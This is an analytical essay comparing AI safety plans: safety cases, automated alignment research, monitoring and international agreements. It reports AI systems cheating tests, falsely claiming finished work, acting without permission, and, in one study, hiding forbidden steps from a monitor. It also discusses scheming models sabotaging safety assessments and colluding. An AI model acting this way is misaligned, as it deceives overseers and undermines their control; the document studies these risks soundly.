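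On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft or nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

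The documents should cover the training itself, the barriers around the model, and live monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the rules for approving them. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and this counts in their performance review. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company must immediately start a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

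This is a much firmer procedure than anything in the 2022 list, where Magma is only supposed to notice when its methods aren't working. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the internal or external use of a model, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it carried out the whole proposal.

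OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after one of them briefly gained limited internet access. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, it resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October with more safeguards. Later that month, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, the kind of discovery the rule about pausing is meant for.

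In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that safety cases were in use and extended gates to later stages. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. These stages depend on how much access a model has, whereas Bowman's depend on its capability.

OpenAI's leaders also wanted capability thresholds. In December they proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the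 thresholds.

### Which measures lasted

The table compares Karnofsky's August 2022 list with the later plans. A measure that reappears need not have come from him.

| Measure | What became of it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reinforcement | Bowman made better supervision of training a central part of alignment work; OpenAI wants to repair training tasks that reward cheating | Reappears |
| Robustness outside training | Bowman asked for evidence that safeguards hold on rare inputs | Reappears, with more emphasis on safeguards |
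| Preventing exploits | OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for ways out of its own systems | Reappears |
| Testing and threat assessment | Results can now stop training or a release | Reappears with more force |
| Legibility | Hobbhahn made readable reasoning essential | Reappears in a narrower form |
| Reading internal states | Bowman hoped for strong evidence from it; Hobbhahn wanted simple monitors at once but put the fundamental research second | Reappears |
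| AI systems checking one another | Automated monitors are common, but the plans pay less attention to collusion | Partly reappears |
| Deliberately limited systems | Hobbhahn still wanted models that don't plan far ahead, but the plans mostly concern general models | Fades |
| Harsher penalties for behaviour that is hard to detect | Has no clear place in the later plans | Fades |
| Security of model weights | Bowman set standards that rise with capability | New to the list |
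| Preparing to pause | Bowman wanted plans to protect the company's finances and morale | New |
| AI welfare | Bowman wanted a small programme before transformative AI and a major one after | New |

Weight security is new to this list, but Karnofsky had already called for it elsewhere in 2022. His list also covers slowing down, but mainly as something Magma would gather evidence for. Bowman wrote that a pause could be expensive enough to ruin an unprepared company.

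AI welfare departs more completely from the 2022 list, which concerns what AI systems might do to people. Bowman thought that developers might soon have systems with something like preferences and long-term relationships, and that a company that waited to consider their interests would struggle to find a defensible policy. He wanted Anthropic to start with easy measures that seemed clearly good, and later to make larger concessions that didn't undermine safety. Since 2022, planners have also given much more attention to safeguards that would work even if a model were trying to cause harm.

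### Testing for misalignment in each plan

Karnofsky's most unusual test gives a misaligned AI a reason to reveal itself. Magma puts the AI in a virtual environment where it is supposed to help weaker AIs but could take control instead. Magma promises to spend $10 million running the environment and then shut down both the environment and the AI, whatever happens. Magma won't punish the AI for taking control, so an AI that wants power has little to gain from behaving well unless it expects some future AI to reward it.

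He also wanted tests that would reveal patterns in misbehaviour. Magma could train weaker models with better or worse supervision, or with more or less adversarial training, and measure how often each misbehaved. It might then be able to predict which kinds of system were dangerous. A separate team would keep a running estimate of the odds of catastrophe. If an audit uncovered deception, Magma should conclude that its methods were failing, look for fundamental improvements and warn others, rather than just penalise the deception and move on.

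Bowman added a requirement for a separate safety case showing that the evaluations would detect what they were designed to detect, because models may recognise an evaluation. He expected the problem to get worse in chapter 2, when models might plan how to influence a test without writing anything down. Every significant advance could then require a new evaluation, which would have to be fast and largely automatic.

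Hobbhahn wanted researchers to understand scheming before they had to detect it in a powerful model. They could create models that show one part of the behaviour and study that part in isolation. He also wanted tests stable enough that developers could use them regularly to compare training methods, though not necessarily train against them.

The bumpers approach comes close to what Karnofsky warned against, since the company finds misbehaviour, changes the training and carries on. The researcher's answer is to treat the cause instead of hiding the symptom, and to share what the company learns with other developers and governments. That helps only if the company finds the right cause. Karnofsky had suggested another protection: keeping some inspection methods out of training altogether. If Magma never rewarded or penalised a model for its internal states, the model would have little pressure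 to disguise them, so examining them would be a much better test.

OpenAI's guidelines apply a similar argument to a model's written reasoning. The automated graders that assign rewards shouldn't see the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to evade monitors that read it. Developers should also track how often models realise they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block a run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. After a serious incident, researchers should rerun parts of training with changes to find the cause, and the company should publish what they learn.

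Test results have already stopped a release. OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quoted. The company hoped to try again by giving the same base model more reinforcement learning, and to build later models from that base.

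On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Hobbhahn's organisation Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can make them do so, whether they have tried to while employees were using them, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

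Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that they would have less access than employees, when OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September that they would have the same access.

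## Using early AI systems to align their successors

A company with a few months to spare can't do much alignment research with human staff alone. Most short-timeline plans therefore rely on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research needed to make later, stronger systems safe.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four AISI researchers, describes this as a loop. Copies of a model called Agent N work with people on ways to align its successor, Agent N+1. Together they estimate how likely the successor is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps align Agent N+2. At first, the agents write code, run experiments and look for failures, while people set the targets and interpret the results. Later, the agents also invent new lines of research and write much of the safety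 assessment, and people act more like a research funding body.

Several things must hold each time around:

- The agents doing the research aren't scheming, or the developer can get good research out of them even if they are.
- They are capable enough to solve the problems their successor poses, which is more likely if the successor is only slightly more capable.
- People, or AI systems they have good reason to trust, can tell good research from bad.
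- The final estimate of the risk is accurate. It must also cover whether anybody will be able to check the new agent's research when its turn comes.

An error that nobody notices is much worse than agents failing to find a solution, because the developer at least knows about the failure. For example, an agent might design an honesty test that misses one kind of lie. The developer could then use the test to approve a model that tells such lies, and that model could help design the tests for its successor.

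If each assessment has, say, a 2% chance of wrongly approving a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten rounds is $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. After the first mistake, the chance of another is probably much higher than 2%, because the scheming model would help with the next assessment and might sabotage it.

### Karnofsky's checks and balances

Karnofsky's nearcasts already contained this loop. In his second phase, Magma uses systems it trusts to align stronger ones, so it can keep its lead safely. The same systems also develop better alignment methods for Magma to share. IAIA could then require any system above a certain capability level to do as well on alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best known methods.

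Magma might get some of this help earlier from deliberately limited systems. For example, if alignment research had become mature enough, a system trained on how alignment researchers work might find useful ideas without being capable enough to be dangerous.

Magma's varied AI systems would also check one another's work, an arrangement Karnofsky called AI checks and balances. He hoped that alignment effort would then grow along with the capabilities of the systems that needed it. Magma could also re-examine early training episodes with AI help that wasn't available at the time.

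When one system claims to have found an input that makes another misbehave, people can easily check by trying the input. Accusations that another system is lying about something no human understands are much harder to check, since the more persuasive system may not be the honest one. Karnofsky suggested training some systems to raise an alarm only when they had found something very serious. Magma could then act on a single warning even if it couldn't follow the dispute behind it. Karnofsky thought that if people were swamped by disputes they couldn't settle, that would at least be good evidence of a serious problem.

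Karnofsky worried that the arrangement could fail if the systems colluded successfully for even one period, because they could use that time to corrupt their own training.

He wanted Magma to advance in small steps, so that it never had an untrusted, poorly understood system vastly more powerful than the ones it had used for longer. Magma might also stop a system from building improved successors that nobody could supervise. He thought many people who confidently expected disaster were picturing a sudden jump from limited systems to extraordinary ones, while many who expected success were picturing systems slightly more capable than people helping to align systems slightly more capable than themselves, and so on.

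Developers can plausibly always choose small steps in capability. Even if a breakthrough made vastly superhuman AI possible overnight, a company could run the new algorithm on much less computing power and get a system only slightly more capable than those it already trusted. Karnofsky didn't know of a good counterargument. But every extra step takes time to test, so a company that can delay only three months may prefer a few large ones.

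Karnofsky found estimates below 10% or above 90% for the chance of an AI takeover in the nearcast unconvincing. He thought the effectiveness of checks and balances was one of the main factors in the outcome.

### OpenAI's version of the plan

OpenAI published a similar plan in August 2022, the same month as Karnofsky's essay on aligning Magma's systems. In *Our approach to alignment research*, Jan Leike and his colleagues proposed using human feedback to train AI systems, then training systems to help people evaluate other systems, and eventually training them to do alignment research themselves. This last step would require only human-level ability in the relevant fields, and they expected a system at that level to be easier to align than one much smarter than people. They also believed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. If so, a few people could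 supervise far more research than they could do themselves.

OpenAI's 2022 post "Our approach to alignment research" acknowledged that using AI to help with evaluation might amplify subtle flaws in the AI assistant. It also acknowledged that the weakest model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

Leike had described the idea on his own blog that March, calling such a system a minimal viable product for alignment. Karnofsky's February sketch already included a system trained for safety research, so neither man needed the other to think of it. Later researchers tend to credit Leike. Bowkis and colleagues, for example, list his work but not Karnofsky's among the plans that inspired their loop. For this part of the nearcasts, the documented influence on later plans came mainly through OpenAI.

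In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to put the idea into practice. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods could detect them.

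That December, the team published a study of how well a weak model can supervise a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, which was much better than its supervisor but below its full ability.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%. The team lasted less than a year, too short a time to tell whether its plan could have worked. Its closure suggests that a company may fail to give automated alignment research enough resources even after publicly promising them. Leike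 continued to work on the problem at Anthropic.

### Bowman's homework and Hobbhahn's century

Bowman called the second chapter of his checklist "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". He thought that in the first chapter Anthropic could accept a small risk of misalignment, because it wouldn't yet trust AI systems with the most important decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it became a global catastrophe. But it would still have to learn to get useful work out of AI systems that are as good as human experts or somewhat better. He saw scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge, as central to this work.

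The standard is much higher by the end of the second chapter. Bowman wanted Anthropic to have "fully, perfectly" solved the core challenges of alignment by then, or a related problem such as corrigibility. Automated researchers at about human level would do most of the work. They would have an advantage over researchers in the first chapter because they would study models much closer to the ones they had to align. People would mainly need to understand the research well enough to judge its progress.

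The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the checklist to the plan of the Underpants Gnomes, cartoon characters who collect underpants and expect a profit but can't explain how one leads to the other. He thought a company that carried out the checklist would be in a vastly better position than one that didn't, but he found no plan in it for solving alignment and no reason to think the listed work would be enough.

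This is a fair description, but any plan to delegate research leaves out the answer the research is supposed to find. Bowman's plan could still be reasonable if he had good grounds to believe that his automated researchers would find a solution and that Anthropic would recognise it. He said more about finding a solution than about recognising one.

One reader, tired of the comparison with the gnomes, pointed to early demonstrations of AI systems doing this kind of research. Another, who struggled to imagine automated alignment working, replied that such demonstrations wouldn't settle the disagreement. That reader's doubts were mostly about far more capable AI, where a method that worked very well on early systems could fail.

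Hobbhahn also relied on AIs to do the work, hoping they could compress a century of human safety research into less than a year. One of his minimum targets was therefore that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research isn't scheming successfully. A company that meets this target doesn't need to know in advance how to align much stronger systems, but one that misses it may get a century's worth of research from a system trying to make that research fail.

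### Carlsmith's case for automating the research

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and former colleague of Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, has examined the loop in several essays. *AI for AI safety*, published in March 2025, distinguishes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them handle still more capable AI, through alignment research, better estimates of risk, or agreements to slow down. If AI does most of the work in the first loop while slow and scarce humans do most of it in the second, Carlsmith expects disaster unless alignment is fairly easy or developers hold back a great deal.

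He thinks the best time to slow down may be in what he calls the sweet spot, when AI systems can radically improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. An earlier pause would mostly give human researchers more time, whereas a pause in the sweet spot would also give more time to AIs doing research. But he notes that earlier restraint might make later restraint easier by giving people practice. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of a developer that races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment.

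A month later, Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* took up Leike's idea of a minimal viable product, meaning AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argued that building such AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that aiming for it first looks better whether or not people could build the superintelligence without AI help. If they could, they could also build the AI researchers first and let them help with the rest. If they couldn't, the AI researchers might still make it possible.

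The argument is strong, but it concerns only what is possible, not what a company will do. The same systems could probably also speed up ordinary AI research, and a company might use them mostly for that. Carlsmith lists too little time, money, staff and computing power among the most serious ways the plan could fail.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can test by experiment or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. He compares it to physics or biology, where scientists have a good record of telling good work from bad. Capabilities research is often even easier to evaluate, because researchers can check whether a metric improved. But some alignment research is more like philosophy or futurism, where people mostly have to judge arguments by thinking about them and have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

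He wants to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. AIs could run huge numbers of experiments, for example on how models generalise or how to detect scheming. He doesn't know how much AI help can improve people's ability to judge research. Helping average online crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory, for instance, seems hard to him.

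People would also not have to hand over control as soon as they had such researchers. They could keep checking the work and step in only when they found a problem. Carlsmith calls it a hand-off when people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good, and treats this as a separate decision.

Scheming AI makes this harder because it could hold back good ideas as well as submit bad ones. A developer can't detect missing research by checking the research it receives. In a later essay, Carlsmith called the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". The developer needs a model to behave well where failure would be catastrophic, after testing it only where failure would be safe. Developers face this problem again with each more powerful generation, although one success would be some evidence that the method works, and the resulting model could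 help with the next attempt.

### Tests of automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested parts of the loop. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that retrains language models to fix safety failures with little human help. The agent reduced failures such as political bias and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic reported that its agents outperformed human researchers on the Superalignment team's problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one's supervision.

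The largest test came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. These included deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task's measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before it saw any results. A monitor then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. Each score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a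 perfect one the method had closed:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}.$$

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third, its score was zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities on three standard tests.

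The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents also beat human researchers, though the comparison favored the agents. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one for every failure, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The scoring may also have been hard on single attempts, since a method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero overall. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero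 and passed the test of general abilities.

For deception, Anthropic reports that its agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. However, the agents cost about $4 an hour in computing, compared with $150 an hour in pay for the researchers.

The agents mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same known technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Starting from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can gradually improve a method against a clear target, but weak evidence that it can find the new ideas that aligning much stronger systems may require.

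In the experiment closest to the loop, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's normal process, closed 72%. These figures cover only the ten failures, and Anthropic didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

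Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance, built training data to imitate a benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the monitor. The model that checked for cheating was also Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warned that future models might not.

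Tests can also miss serious problems in a finished model. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. The company has since added tests for this behaviour. In an automated loop, the flawed model might already have been working on its successor before the problem was found.

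In September 2026, OpenAI made a broader claim about AI research in general. In *Research acceleration*, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. An intern equally good at all AI research would speed up both of Carlsmith's loops, and OpenAI would decide how much of the intern's time to spend on safety. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

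### Research that people can't check

Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure, partly because automating such work is comparatively safe. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable one. They argue that because of such tasks, AI systems doing research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of them is scheming.

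People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training rewards AI for research that looks right to human judges, so the remaining mistakes will be the ones judges tend to miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". And some arguments for a model's safety may be too hard for people to follow.

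Current models already show signs of the problem. When a coding task is impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of cases. People can still catch most such errors fairly easily, but that may change as tasks become harder to verify.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies suggest a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be one in ten billion. But if all ten assume that the model can't recognise a test, and there is a 5% chance that it can, the chance that they all mislead is at least about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be a bigger problem when AIs do the research, because copies of one model share their training and often make the same mistakes.

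Scientists usually recover from their errors because later experiments reveal them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a developer that discovers its error only after deploying a powerful misaligned system may be unable to correct it.

Some of Carlsmith's readers thought this put alignment at a permanent disadvantage. One pointed out that developers can judge capabilities by an objective measure such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. If capabilities research is easier to automate, working harder on automated alignment won't remove that difference. In one exchange, Carlsmith accepted that what ultimately matters is how easy research is to verify, but he thought experiments and formal methods were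 among the most important reasons some research is easy to verify.

Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They all want reliable ways to supervise research that nobody can easily check. Bowkis et al. see two main options. Developers could train AI on easier tasks and rely on good behaviour carrying over to harder ones, or they could improve human judgement, for instance by breaking a hard question into easier parts. Neither option is ready, but Carlsmith hopes automated experiments will help make them ready in time. The 2026 studies don't yet show whether such experiments can.

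### Philosophical questions and AIs to defer to

Other critics thought Bowman had defined the problem too narrowly. One commenter asked why anyone should expect developers or governments that can steer powerful AI to steer it well, since they might be corrupted by power or make philosophical mistakes about what is good. The commenter noticed that Bowman left such questions to outside institutions without asking whether those institutions could handle them, or how developers might make AI better at philosophy.

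Anthropic has good reason to leave these decisions to legitimate institutions, as Bowman hoped, but that doesn't help if no wise institution exists when somebody has to make them.

In response to Bowman, Greenblatt proposed ending the loop earlier, at systems that can replace the best human experts without being much smarter. Ideally, these systems would be somewhat less clever than the experts and make up for it with speed and knowledge. He doubted that anyone could "perfectly" solve alignment on Bowman's schedule, and saw few research projects that might plausibly do it. He also feared that such a plan would encourage people to build wildly superhuman AI as soon as they could.

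People would have to be able to trust these systems at least as much as they trust well-regarded humans, including on difficult questions where nobody can check the answer. The systems would need to have good philosophical judgement and make a real effort on such questions, so it wouldn't be enough to show that they weren't plotting against anyone. The systems could then advise people on what to do next, which might be to wait longer, switch to a completely different kind of AI, or develop emulations of human minds.

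Greenblatt wanted at least three years between reaching such systems and needing much smarter ones to stay competitive. AI labour could help secure this time, for example by improving the methods that governments use to monitor data centres and verify agreements. He expected the US government and its allies to enforce this delay. Another commenter doubted that the US government would be willing or able to do so, at least without using the new AI systems in unsafe ways.

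He didn't consider human-level systems safe by default. He put the risk from them at around 25% with only a token effort at safety, and he thought even the lower risk that a serious effort might achieve would be unacceptable in absolute terms. He argued that the risk is much easier to reduce at this level than after AI has become far smarter than people.

His proposal answers the philosophical objection better than Bowman's does, because it requires developers to give AIs good judgement before handing them any decisions. It also requires fewer successful rounds of the loop before people can pause and reassess. But people would still have to decide when an AI's judgement on uncheckable questions was good enough to rely on, and they couldn't leave that decision to the AI.

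## From an imagined international agency to governments

Greenblatt's proposal to stop at human-level systems works only if somebody can hold every rival back for about three years. He gave that job to the US government and its allies, whereas Karnofsky's nearcasts had given it to IAIA, an imagined international agency.

The initials stand for International AI Agency, a name Karnofsky modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He left its legal form open. A private nonprofit could inspect AI projects only with their permission, whereas a regulator could demand access. Governments that recognised the agency might also arrange in advance to help it. For example, the US Congress could authorise the executive branch to act on the agency's formal recommendations. But Karnofsky mostly pictured an agency that relied on informal legitimacy. It would attract the best experts and argue its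 case so well that governments followed its advice by default.

Before anyone has a system that is both transformative and safe, IAIA tries to find out how close each major project is to dangerous AI and how well it tests its models. It can publicly criticise a careless company, or give a careful one an endorsement that helps it recruit or get computing power. With legal backing, it could also penalise a company or shut it down. It also shares safety findings, trains people and helps companies make deals with one another.

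Once Magma has safe and powerful systems, IAIA can use them too. It might place monitoring AIs inside other projects or help restrict Magma's products to states that accept its inspections. Karnofsky also speculated about chips with built-in features that would let outsiders monitor their use or even switch them off. Developers could give one another access to these features, somewhat as members of the Treaty on Open Skies let one another's aircraft observe their territory.

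If this wasn't enough, IAIA would ask governments to suppress dangerous projects, by force if necessary. Karnofsky thought asking was risky, because a government that learns how powerful AI is about to become may decide to deploy it before its rivals do. He therefore wanted people with strong existing relationships to make the request. In his third phase, IAIA might broker a settlement between governments competing for global dominance.

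Karnofsky could leave much of this vague because he had assumed that Magma and IAIA both act well and trust each other. He noted that monitoring might raise major political and technical problems, but set them aside. If IAIA could not trust developers, it would need a way to check what they tell it, and governments willing to act on the results.

### An international laboratory or an American one

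In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly support it, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development. Narrower AI applications could continue. The proposal didn't address whether such a moratorium was politically feasible or what laws it would require.

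MAGIC would do the jobs of both Magma and IAIA. If the moratorium held, the consortium would have no rivals and therefore no inaction risk, so it could delay for as long as its members agreed. But Karnofsky's IAIA was separate from the developers it monitored. MAGIC's members would have to oversee a laboratory they also owned and hoped to profit from, and no comparable project would exist elsewhere to test the laboratory's claims.

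Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected a national project instead. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought a startup couldn't protect its models from Chinese spies and shouldn't control a weapon as powerful as superintelligence. The AI companies might remain formally private, as defence contractors do. The United States would lead a coalition of democracies and offer other countries some of the technology's benefits if they accepted limits on their own AI development.

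Aschenbrenner's project serves a purpose similar to that of Magma's deliberate delay. He thought it would matter greatly for safety whether America led by one or two years or by only a couple of months. But in his plan the government decides how to use that time, and there is no neutral agency to tell it that its systems are too dangerous.

Espionage could also erase the lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), whose notes link to Aschenbrenner's essays, examines the weaknesses of a national project. American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, which China could use for surveillance or sabotage. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years, and Taiwan makes and packages most of the advanced chips. If China can steal the project's models, the government may believe it has a year to spend on safety when it has almost no time.

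Hobbhahn gave governments a smaller role in January 2025. He assumed that they would help protect the leading project but wouldn't stop the race, so almost every measure in his plan was one a company could take. One reply to his post asked for a separate plan led by government. This was a reasonable request, because a company can improve its own monitoring and security but can't make a competitor in another country wait.

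### A verified halt

Researchers who wanted governments to stop the race returned to international enforcement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and track the chips needed for it. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The halt might last for decades, but people could keep using existing, safe AI applications.

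The longer 2025 version of the proposal acknowledged that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might reveal sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. It accepted these drawbacks on the grounds that a race to superintelligence would be even more dangerous.

Karnofsky had wanted governments to suppress AI development only if gentler methods failed, but Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone could build a system too dangerous to control. They believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could weaken it. If developers learn to train dangerous models on far fewer chips, inspectors will have to find much smaller projects. Scher and colleagues also conceded that the political will for an agreement didn't yet exist.

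Verification has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to track chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in. Or chips could contain mechanisms that prove their location remotely. Either method would give a treaty agency some of the knowledge that IAIA was assumed to have, although knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing.

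### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and better known as Plan A, is a much more detailed proposal for government action. It is a year-by-year story about a future the project recommends but doesn't predict. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments in the story try to move as fast as they safely can, so Axios' *First look* (2026) was a little misleading when it summed up the recommendation as slowing everything down. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good decisions in the story. Everyone else behaves realistically, and China cheats if it has a reason to.

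The main events happen in this order:

1. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. After several alarming advances, the US government concludes that it can't control AI while the race continues, and the president proposes joint regulation to China.
2. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move almost all of them to licensed data centres that both sides can audit.
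3. From the early 2030s, private companies train stronger models in these data centres. Both governments limit how capable the models may be, and raise the limit together.
4. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI reaches roughly the level of the greatest human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment and other problems.
5. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Humans continue to make policy, and the AIs go on to build superintelligence.

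China has reason to accept because it shares some of America's fears about rapid change and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Other countries join later, in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but they have much less influence.

Controlling new chips is relatively easy because few companies design or manufacture them, and all are in the United States, China or places that depend on those two countries. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records can help trace the rest. Alexander reports an estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The equipment for monitoring what the chips compute would take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours reported that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

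The AIs doing alignment research in the 2030s don't have to be fully trustworthy. They work in data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Karnofsky and Bowman described much the same loop of AIs aligning their successors, but here no competitor is about to overtake the developer, which has years to complete the loop.

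### Using the delay well

Karnofsky measured Magma's opportunity in months. One of Plan A's co-authors argues in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that time can be a poor measure, since a well-run five-year slowdown might reduce the risk much more than a badly run ten-year one. The amount of useful safety research matters more, as does its relevance to the systems people eventually build. For example, years of research on pre-Transformer AI might have been of little use for later systems.

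The deal also lets developers choose safer methods that are less efficient. Without it, a company that insists on readable reasoning may lose to one that doesn't. Under Plan A, both governments could ban unreadable reasoning and let developers make up for the lost performance with more computing power. Developers could accept a larger penalty than Hobbhahn was willing to, because a verified agreement would impose it on all of them.

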